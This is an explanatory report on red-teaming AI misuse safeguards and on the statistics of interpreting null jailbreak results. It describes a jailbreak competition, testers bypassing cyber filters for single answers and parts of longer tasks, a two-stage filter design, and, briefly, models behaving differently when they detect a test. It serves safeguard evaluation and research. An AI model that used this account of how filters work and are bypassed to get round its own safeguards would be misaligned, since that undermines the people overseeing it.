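# Testing whether AI safeguards can be bypassed, and disclosing the results

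## What safeguard testing is and who relies on it

Companies that build large AI models add misuse safeguards, which are technical measures meant to stop people from getting harmful help from the models, such as working malware or a route to a biological weapon. Safeguard testing means attacking these measures on purpose. A red team (people paid or invited to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it) or an automated program tries to get forbidden help from the model, and the organiser records what got through and how much effort it took. An input or method that succeeds is called a jailbreak. Developers publish many results in system cards, the reports on abilities, risks and safety tests that they release with new models.

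One such result appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a model it released on 9 June. Anthropic and the testing company Gray Swan were running a public competition that rewarded jailbreaks of Anthropic's new safeguards against cyberattacks. By 5 June, competitors had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated took about 1,000 hours. None had produced a universal jailbreak, which in this test meant a method that unblocks most or all cyber tasks. Two jailbreaks had worked on specific tasks, both among the simpler ones in the set.

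That result shows little more than that the people who chose to take part, with the tools they had, did not find a method that broad in about a thousand hours of work. Any further conclusion depends on what exactly they attacked and how, and Anthropic supplied several details that weaken the headline result. The public competitors attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than Fable 5, and its safeguards were similar but not identical. A private competition on Fable 5 itself drew only 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Participants had no access to the API (the interface through which software can query a model automatically), which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block.

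Specialist testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked under fewer restrictions and got further when they attacked the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the jailbreak to work for several steps of a longer task, though not reliably to the end. The institute called these results interim and warned that the time its testers took does not measure how robust Fable 5 is relative to other models.

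On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company cited thousands of hours of red-teaming and repeated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

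That was consistent with Amazon's finding, since a narrow bypass does not refute a claim about universal ones. Anthropic later reported, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored general access on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce. Later that month, the research organisation FAR.AI also reported, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), no universal jailbreak on Fable 5 below an estimated cost of $14,000. So the null result (a search that found no jailbreak) seems to have been accurate, but it left open whether a narrower bypass was dangerous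 enough to act on. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specifics, so the public has mostly the company's side of that argument.

### What stands between a user and the model

A tester may attack a model or a whole system. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, uses "model" for the trained neural network and "system" for the application a company builds with it, including parts such as the interface and safety filters. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, the numbers a network learns in training, but differ in what Anthropic has built around those weights.

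The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Filters around the model check what goes in and what comes out. These are usually smaller AI systems called classifiers. Fable 5's cyber filter works in two stages. A probe checks all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the intermediate values the network computes while it handles a text). It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether the conversation stops. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 then answers in Fable 5's place. Because the filters run separately from the model, talking the model out of a refusal does not switch them off. Anthropic made this point in response to a researcher's claimed bypass, SecurityWeek reported.

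An AI developer has to decide how readily its filters should trigger. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes. It aims to block prohibited uses such as ransomware, and also high-risk "dual-use" work such as developing exploits, which legitimate security testers do every day. It expects to let many low-risk dual-use requests through but still blocks a large share of them, and it intends to leave benign work such as debugging alone. The probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway form a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which frustrates more innocent users. A jailbreak that only unlocks requests within the margin gives an attacker little, and at the end of June Anthropic believed that every Fable 5 jailbreak reported so far was of this kind. That may well be right, but Anthropic both sets the margin and judges which findings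 fall inside it.

Another layer of safeguards controls who can use a model. Developers can verify customers, reserve a less restricted model for vetted partners, and ban accounts that they catch in abuse. After release, they also monitor the model's use and patch its safeguards. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and the filter retrained in late June was one such patch. Readers can learn little about bans or patches from a competition held before release, since the competitors have permission to keep attacking.

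The layers also don't cover all subjects equally. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, put the time needed to jailbreak one model at about 5 hours for a narrow category of biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A system card can accurately report the 5-hour figure, and people can still post harmful outputs from the same model soon after its release.

### Measuring the model and measuring its safeguards

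Elicitation is testers' term for deliberately trying to get a behaviour out of a model. They do it with safeguards off to measure what the model can do, and with safeguards on to measure how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

Anthropic has tested models both with and without safeguards. In a test of writing exploits for part of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 without safeguards produced a full working exploit in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The company also built an automated attacker on an older Claude model and had it try to steer Fable 5, with its safeguards on, through a series of short cyber tasks. The attacker completed 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7, both with their default safeguards.

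People can easily confuse the two measurements because an outside tester who gets only the finished product may have to break its safeguards to find out what the underlying model can do. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists breaking safeguards as one way to explore capability, along with careful prompting, extra training and giving the model tools.

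A model can score low because it is incapable, because the safeguards stopped it, or because the test was too weak to bring the behaviour out. Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure on Fable 5 would point to refusals and blocks rather than incapacity. The automated attacker's success on older models suggests that it works, at least against weaker defences. That success doesn't show whether the attacker resembles a skilled human, and the UK testers needed only hours to start getting single answers.

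A strong safeguard can also make a capable model look weak. On one benchmark of exploit development, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 runs. Opus 4.8 handles the flagged requests, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 perform almost identically on cyber tasks. Someone who tested only Fable 5 could mistakenly conclude that the underlying model had gained no new hacking ability.

A weak test is probably the hardest explanation to check from outside. After about a year of testing, the AI Security Institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much from a system as a well-motivated actor could. For much of its biology testing, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, without the usual training against harmful requests, but even this version showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of the tasks. The company doubted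 that this changed its conclusions.

### Why releases now depend on safeguards

How much a jailbreak matters depends on how much harm the model could do, and Anthropic no longer assumes that its strongest models are incapable of serious harm. It treats Mythos 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, meaning it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The company judged that Mythos 5 falls short of "CB-2", the level at which a model could replace the scarce experts a team needs to develop novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

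Fable 5 is the same model, on general release. Anthropic considers this acceptable because of the protections around the model: filters, access controls, a bounty programme, quick responses to jailbreaks and security against theft of the weights. With these in place, it rates the catastrophic risk at the CB-1 level as low but not negligible. Anthropic also says in its account of its risk process that, where it has put the necessary protections in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the answer matters less. The assessment of risk then depends more on whether the protections work.

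The practice goes back at least to May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections (ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3) before it had determined whether the model required them. It has since put the corresponding chemical and biological filters on all its recent frontier models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company at first considered a Mythos-class model too disruptive for any existing safeguards, but released a public version less than three months later. On 1 September it again released separate versions, Fable 5.1 for everybody and Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields like cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's decision to add safeguards does not always depend on a formal risk level. It placed Mythos 5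 in the lower of its two cybersecurity tiers but added blocking filters to the public version because the model had performed so strongly in tests.

People have come to rely on AI safeguards faster than methods for measuring them have developed. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or how they compare across models.

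### The UK institute's five steps

The UK institute has proposed a procedure in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, with a template of concrete questions for developers to answer. It also summarised the procedure in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, the name it used until February 2025.

The developer begins by stating what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they must stop, and what it is assuming. For instance, a usage rule against malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model. Much of the Fable 5 dispute concerns how these requirements are stated. Anthropic wrote that it expected its filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The UK testers got past them for single answers within hours and for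 parts of longer tasks within days. Whether the filters held up depends on what counts as a failure, which Anthropic's stated expectation does not specify.

The next step is a plan that lists the safeguards. The institute distinguishes three kinds. System safeguards stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, access safeguards keep dangerous people out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. The institute leaves out protection against theft of the model, which is a sizeable gap in practice. Anthropic thinks that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, and jailbreak tests do not measure that risk.

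The developer then gathers evidence, which can include red-teaming of single components or all of them together, runs on fixed sets of test requests, and automated attacks. The institute considers third parties an important part of this step. They can produce evidence, as a bounty platform or red-teaming firm does, or assess the developer's evidence. The fourth step is to plan regular reassessments after release, because new jailbreaks keep appearing.

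Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and writes a justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to meet them. The AI Security Institute sees value in showing this justification to relevant third parties for criticism and in publishing a version, redacted where needed. It accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and need not be shared with everyone. It went on to give an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

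These are recommendations, and they leave much to the developer, which sets the requirement, assembles the evidence and makes the final judgement. Outsiders can contribute and object, but they have no veto under the procedure.

### Who uses the results

The developer uses the test results first, to decide whether to release a model and to find what needs repair. Governments now read them closely too. After the June episode, Anthropic promised US officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards so they could run their own tests before broad release. It also reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new filters and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Auditors, the outside bodies that check a company's claims, need to see the success criteria and the underlying records, because the number of hours spent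 testing gives them almost nothing to check.

Customers are affected both when safeguards fail and when they block legitimate work. Users lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks because of a reported bypass, and the fix made the filters more likely to interrupt routine coding and debugging. Members of the public mostly cannot test safeguards themselves, so they depend on what others publish. The institute argued in its *Early lessons* that independent evaluation helps them because outside testers can check a company's claims without sharing its conflicts of interest. It also thought the science was too new for an independent test to certify any system as safe.

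## What a failed search for a jailbreak can prove

Testers who find no universal jailbreak may have attacked a strong system, or they may have searched badly. Doctors and software engineers already have statistical methods for the same problem, judging the risk of a failure that nobody has seen yet. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies some of these methods to AI safety tests. It is a July 2026 preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company. Kaur calls the mathematics elementary and traces the central result to a 1983 medical paper. The preprint's contribution is to work out which claims a given test can support. Kaur thinks developers read too much into clean results, and that critics go too far when they call safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test requests) close to worthless.

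### What zero harmful answers rule out

Suppose testers send a model n harmful requests, and each has the same probability p of producing a harmful answer, whatever the outcomes of the others. The probability that none produces a harmful answer is (1 − p)^n. If none does, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value at which that result would have a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For the 520 requests in AdvBench, a public benchmark, the bound is about 0.57%, or one harmful answer in 174 requests.

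For more than about 30 trials, 3/n is a good approximation, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications. A surgeon with 100 uneventful operations can say only that the risk is probably below 3%.

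The test can also miss rates well below the bound. A model that answers 0.1% of harmful requests would pass the 520-request test with probability 0.999^520, or about 59%. Kaur calls this the probability of false certification. If a developer needs the rate to be below 0.1%, a model that just misses that standard will pass more than half the time.

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of a clean result on 520 requests | Requests needed to bring that chance below 5% |
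|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |

Ruling out a failure rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many requests. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to rule out a rate of 1% but not 0.1%. Whether 0.1% matters depends on the kind of harm and on how many people use the model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in a test can still happen many times after release.

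The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test of this size would come out clean less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of being below the bound. The bound is also a poor estimate of the true rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that 95% upper bounds, chosen to be conservative, can backfire when people reuse them in later predictions or decisions. A risk analyst who enters 0.57% as the model's actual rate could overstate the danger many times over and perhaps spend money on the wrong safeguard.

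### How far a clean result should move someone's belief

To get from a test result to a belief about a system, one needs a comparison. Kaur compares two hypotheses: that the system carries elevated risk (H1), and that its risk is acceptable (H0). Let q1 be the probability that one trial produces harm if H1 is true, and q0 the same probability if H0 is true. With n independent trials and no harm in any of them, the likelihood ratio is

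[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n

The top of the fraction, raised to the power n, is the probability of a null result against the risky system, and the bottom, raised to the same power, is that probability against the acceptable system. Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is risky by the ratio of these two probabilities gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, while a ratio of 0.1 turns even odds into one to ten.

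If q1 = 0.1% and q0 = 0.05% for the 520-request benchmark, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who thought the system had a 50% chance of being the riskier kind should lower that estimate to about 43%. Kaur usually compares a rate with half that rate, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. A clean result is stronger evidence when the two kinds of system differ more. If the acceptable system never gave a harmful answer, q0 would be zero and the ratio would fall to 0.59, which equals the probability of false certification.

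A skilled attack can distinguish risky systems from acceptable ones much better than a benchmark can. Suppose a red team's campaign breaks 90% of risky systems and only 10% of acceptable ones, so q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1. Kaur uses these invented values for illustration. After one failed campaign, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and the odds that the system is risky fall by a factor of nine. After two, the ratio is about 0.012. A benchmark with q1 = 0.1% and q0 = 0.05% would need roughly 4,400 failed prompts to lower the odds as much as one failed campaign.

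If q1 = q0 = 0.9, the team breaks nine in ten systems of either kind, and the ratio is (0.1/0.1)^n, which is 1 however often the team repeats its campaign. A failure would be equally surprising whether the system is risky or acceptable, so it should not change the odds. Neither should a success, because the ratio for a success is q1/q0, which is also 1. This is why Kaur considers the attack success rate the wrong measure of a test's worth, because it gives q1 and leaves out q0. In a milder case, with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.85, five failed campaigns shift the odds less than one failed campaign by the team that could tell the systems apart.

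The conclusion holds only for the two hypotheses chosen. If a method that normally breaks nearly everything failed ten times in a row, a reader would suspect that neither hypothesis was true, perhaps because the test was broken or the safeguards were far stronger than what the testers had called acceptable. Testers therefore have to define an acceptable system before q0 means anything, and a developer who claims unusually strong safeguards should probably set that standard high.

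Kaur also compares a clean benchmark with one that produced a single harmful answer. At q1 = 0.1% and n = 520, the single harmful answer raises the odds of elevated risk by a factor of 1.54, which is more than the clean result lowers them. At q1 = 1%, the clean result is the stronger evidence, by a factor of 1.4 on a logarithmic scale. Kaur presents this as a point in favour of benchmarks, but it is weaker than it sounds because a model with a 1% rate should give about five harmful answers in 520, so a single harmful answer is also evidence for the lower rate, as a clean result is.

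How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes a security certificate for medical devices whose rules specified neither how much automated testing to do nor how much remaining risk to allow. Individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience. Kaur would set the threshold in advance, at 1/(L × O), where L is how many times worse it is to release a risky model than to delay unnecessarily, and O is the prior odds that the model is risky. A regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than a delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a ratio of 0.01 or lower. A clean benchmark reaches that ratio with 915 prompts if the rate is 1%, and with 92,097 if the rate is 0.01%. A benchmark limited to 100,000 prompts cannot even halve the odds if the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur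 does not claim that the rates for chemical or biological misuse are that low, since nobody has measured them well.

### What counts as one trial

All of these formulas depend on the number of independent trials, which testers can easily inflate. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred requests, adapting each one to the last reply, has run only one trial, because the requests are neither independent nor alike. To run a second trial, the testers have to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting the requests within a campaign as separate trials.

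Applying the 3/n rule to the roughly 100,000 attempts in Anthropic's public competition would give a bound of 0.003%, but that bound would mean very little because competitors learn from their own earlier attempts. The number of competitors would be a better value for n, but only if they worked separately and each made a serious effort.

A related problem is that benchmarks often contain many prompts written from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse its paraphrases too. The usual correction divides the number of prompts, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from under 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur warns that using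 the corrected number in the earlier formulas gives only a rough answer, and recommends a statistical model that accounts for the dependence directly.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured how much this matters in ordinary capability tests. One reading test has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error (a measure of how uncertain an average is). Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so the test was only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. On another reading test the standard error grew by only 10%, so readers can't guess the correction without the data. Most readers have no way to check it. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such statistics, researchers still largely publish evaluation scores without any error bar.

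Sampling several answers per prompt also makes the count harder to interpret. For Claude 2, released in 2023, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced an answer worse than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. The share of harmful answers would be closer to what users experience, but it can't be calculated from the published numbers. Treating all 1,640 answers as independent trials would also be a mistake, because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar.

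### Why a test needs a positive control

Expert campaigns are expensive, so testers run few of them, which makes the zero-event bound nearly useless. By the exact formula, twenty separate failed campaigns show only that a campaign's chance of success is below about 14%, five show that it is below 45%, and one shows that it is below 95%. A single failed campaign can still be strong evidence, as in the example with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1, but only if testers know how often the same team succeeds when there is a jailbreak to find.

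A positive control provides this. Testers first try their method on a system that they know to be vulnerable, and the share of campaigns that succeed is an estimate of q1. Without it, Kaur writes, nobody can weigh a null result at all. Developers routinely build suitable reference models, such as versions without safeguards, but almost never report how often the test procedure worked on them. (To learn whether they can get past filters, though, testers need a control that has filters with a known hole.)

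Medicine has a similar requirement. When a study reports that a drug had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. In software testing, Böhme notes that statistical guarantees cover only the kinds of vulnerability that the testing tool can detect. In a safeguard test, an automatic grader might miss a harmful answer in an unusual format. Running the control through the same grader would reveal at least some of these errors.

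A few control runs give only a rough estimate of q1. If a team breaks the control in nine campaigns out of ten, the best guess for q1 is 0.9, but the lower 95% bound is about 0.61. With q0 still at 0.1, a later failed campaign would cut the odds by a factor of about 2.3 if q1 is 0.61, rather than 9 if q1 is 0.9.

The control also has to resemble the real target. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models and found that attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. A method that breaks an older, weaker model may therefore be much less likely to break its successor, even if the successor has the same kind of vulnerability. This is a concern for Anthropic's automated attacker, which did well only against older Claude models. The control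 will also overstate a method's chance of success if the target model behaves differently when it detects a test.

Estimating q0 is harder, because it requires a system that everybody agrees is acceptable. Testers who can't find one can use an upper limit for q0 instead. That makes the null result look weaker than it is, which is the safer error.

### From trials to hours

Companies often describe red-teaming by its length. Kaur counts trials, so the conversion to hours here is the writer's own. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ (lambda) per hour, at random moments that don't depend on each other, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence limit on λ of about 3/T, which is the rule of three with hours in place of patients. After a thousand hours without a find, the limit is about 0.003 per hour, or one find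 per 333 hours. The chance that an attacker finds a jailbreak in 100 hours could then be as high as 26%. If people outside the company put in a thousand hours between them, the chance could be as high as 95%.

Those are worst cases. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a more central forecast for software used in tasks like flying aircraft, also assuming a constant failure rate. An observer with no prior opinion who has seen the software run for a given time without failure should expect a 50% chance that it will run that long again without failure. More generally, after t0 hours without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is t0/(t0 + t). By the same formula, if a jailbreak search has found nothing in 1,000 hours, there is a one in ten chance that another 9,000 hours would also find nothing.

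Prior evidence can justify more confidence than a test alone, but the test then contributes little of that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an engineer who wants to claim a typical time to failure of a million hours after testing for a thousand, and who must believe the claim almost fully before the test begins. They considered other grounds for such a belief, such as a good development process or success with similar products, and concluded that these usually support only modest claims. Developers of AI safeguards have less history to draw on than aircraft engineers had, so it seems unlikely that they can justify stronger claims.

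A constant rate is mostly not a reasonable assumption for people who attack AI safeguards. They learn as they work, as the UK AI Security Institute's testers did over their days with Fable 5. If a jailbreak takes twenty hours of preparation, a thousand people who try for an hour each will never find it, yet their effort counts the same in the formula as that of fifty people who work for twenty hours each. Attackers also share methods, so one person's partial success can raise everyone's rate on the same day. Their tools improve too, and Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models are better attackers.

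The rate can also fall, because testers tend to find the easy weaknesses first, and once the developer repairs those, the next ones take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini show this with a military command and control system. As engineers fixed faults, its estimated average time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054, but the total testing time had to rise from 6,380 to 74,364, in the same units. Repairs also make earlier test hours harder to use as evidence, since testers spent them on a different version of the system. A bad repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards. By this reasoning, a company that patches its filter in the last week of a test should not simply add the hours from before the patch to the hours after it.

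Part of the hours calculation holds even if the rate of finds changes during the search. As long as finds occur independently, a search without any puts the expected number of finds in those hours below three. That limit doesn't apply to later hours under different conditions. If a new tool makes attackers ten times as fast, they can do in 100 hours the searching that used to take 1,000.

What a failed search proves also depends on why it stopped. According to *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025), an automated search that checks every possibility within fixed limits without finding a jailbreak proves that none exists within those limits, but a search that runs out of time is inconclusive. Between 41% and 70% of the paper's searches on two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model ran out of time. Human red-teaming almost always does too. More computing power helps only up to a point. Looking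 back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computers had made very long tests feasible. Doubts about the test equipment and the scoring then mattered more than the length of the test.

### When one reusable jailbreak is enough

A more basic objection to most of this is that a harm rate describes what happens when somebody draws requests from a pool, whereas a determined attacker looks for one method that works, reuses it, and may publish it for others to copy. Once that happens, it hardly matters that the model refused 99.99% of the requests in a benchmark.

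Kaur accepts the central point that a clean result on one collection of requests puts no upper limit on harm in another unless something connects the two. The dangerous requests might make up a tiny share of the test but nearly all of what attackers send. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those were ordinary queries, though, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare with. Publishing the prompts creates another problem. As the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) points out, developers can train against public prompts and raise their scores without making the model more robust.

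Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, replace the average rate with a measure they call worst-query risk. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer if someone asks it many times. Many queries that the model refuses once still have a small probability of working. The researchers then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in a small test to the highest one they would expect in a much larger set. They tried this on several Claude models with computer-written queries about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

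This gives more information than the count of zero successes alone. It also comes closer to measuring what an attacker cares about, since an attacker would want to reuse the query most likely to work. But the method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and the researchers limited the misuse experiments to attackers who don't adapt. The forecast therefore doesn't cover a person who invents a new kind of attack. Böhme describes a similar technique for software, with the same limitation. It estimates the chance of seeing a new behaviour from the number of behaviours that have appeared exactly once.

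The objection that a rate per request is the wrong quantity seems right for universal jailbreaks. The analysis applies if the event is a campaign finding a universal jailbreak rather than a request producing a harmful answer. Then q1 is the chance that a campaign finds one when the safeguards are weak, q0 is the chance when they are acceptable, and the likelihood ratio works as before. Testers still need separate campaigns and a positive control.

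But the resulting probability has to be extremely small, because one success anywhere may be enough. If each campaign has a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, a hundred independent campaigns after release have a 63% chance of producing at least one. By the 3/n rule, a developer who wants 95% confidence that the chance of at least one success stays below 5% would need about sixty failed test campaigns for every real campaign after release, which is more than any company can run.

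A null result can support a claim about how hard the safeguards are for a given kind of attacker to beat with given tools and time, but it is weak evidence that no jailbreak exists. Kaur makes nearly the same point about whether any method can make a model produce a harmful output. On that question, a null result has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however many trials it includes. A single reproduced success, from a procedure with a 1% false alarm rate, has a ratio of 100. The ordinary harm rate remains useful for assessing the risk from people who make little effort, such as users who type in a dangerous question once and accept the refusal.

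### What testers would have to publish

Kaur ends with a 22-entry reporting template that a developer would fill in for each model and each category of harm. The first entries cover the threat the test is meant to represent, the procedure, what counts as one trial, and the exact numbers of trials and harmful results. The developer then reports the corrections for related prompts and the upper confidence bound. Further entries cover q1 with the control that produced it, q0 or a limit on it, and the resulting likelihood ratio. The developer also states the strongest claim the numbers allow, how closely the test resembles real use, and how well attacks from outside the test set worked.

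Kaur found only one harm rate with both exact counts in nine company documents, but says developers already have most of this information. That is probably too optimistic about q1 and q0, which require separate experiments on other systems and which Kaur concedes elsewhere are difficult to estimate. The template also uses m for the number of answers per prompt, whereas the text uses it for the number of prompts in a family, so a developer would have to say which grouping the correction covers. The template has no separate entries for the testers' skill, hours or level of access to the system. In an expert campaign these largely determine q1, and a reader could learn little from a control run under different conditions.

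The last entry covers whether the harm may be too rare for a benchmark of any feasible size to detect. If so, Kaur thinks the developer should say that null results cannot certify this category and name the other evidence it relies on.

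## From hours of attack to an estimate of risk

A red team that works for weeks without finding a jailbreak learns something about how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards. The developer still has to judge whether that much effort would deter the people who might do harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate this. The UK AI Security Institute, where some of the researchers work, presents the method as one of several possible approaches. The paper's example uses a hypothetical developer and hypothetical numbers.

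This developer wants to show that one kind of misuse of its assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm, which it might state in deaths or dollars a year. It already knows that the assistant could help with this harm without safeguards, so it can't argue that the model is too weak to help. It considers attackers who are novices, meaning people who work alone, have little or no experience in the field and have less than $30,000 to spend.

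### Measuring the delay

Specialists in the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask at each stage. If some real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can use milder substitutes, but it then has to show that it trained its safeguards to refuse these as thoroughly as the real ones. The people who build the safeguards don't see the set, so they can't tune the safeguards to it.

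The red team then tries to get the requests answered. Testers may word them however they like, split them into parts and start with the easiest. They hand in whatever they extracted, and a grader scores it from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the answer from the model without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests they fulfilled against the time they spent getting around the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call this a safeguard evasion cost curve.

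Measuring time avoids a problem with attack success rates. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Scale AI, describes a team that makes one successful jailbreak, stops, and reports a success rate of 100%. If the team also tries 99 jailbreaks that don't work, the rate falls to 1%, although the model is just as vulnerable. On an evasion curve, the 99 failed attempts would appear as time spent.

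Some safeguards, such as account bans, are easier to test separately. If the developer kept banning its testers, they would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would be noisier. So the testers keep their accounts, and the developer tells them when it would have issued a ban and adds a penalty to their time. A second red team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers can't use.

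If jailbreaks are rare, the developer has little to patch during the main test, so patching needs its own test. When a tester does find a jailbreak, the developer can make several variations of it and give each to a different tester, to get more than one chance to see how well patching works. Finally, the developer combines all the curves into one and extends the trend beyond the test period.

### How much misuse the delay prevents

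An "uplift model" turns this delay into an estimate of harm. It compares how long an attack takes without the assistant, with an unprotected assistant, and with a safeguarded one, then compares these times with how long people are willing to persist. The following table uses invented figures for 1,000 people who would try to cause large-scale harm. For simplicity, the example assumes that everyone who persists long enough completes an attempt.

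| Situation | Weeks needed | Share who persist that long | Completed attempts | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 30 | 3% | 30 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 | 20% | 200 | 170 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 25 | 4% | 40 | 10 |
| The same, after someone shares a jailbreak | 10 | 20% | 200 | 170 |

The safeguards add 15 weeks of work, which reduces the number of added attempts from 170 to 10, even though the 40 people who persist for 25 weeks still bypass them and get their answers.

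In the full model, the chance of success rises gradually with time instead of jumping at a fixed week. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time people invest, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The assistant's uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant, and only p(t) differs between the two. (The published formula for the case without an assistant contains the curve for the unprotected one, which looks like a misprint.)

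To get p(t) for the safeguarded assistant, the developer stretches the curve for the unprotected one:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

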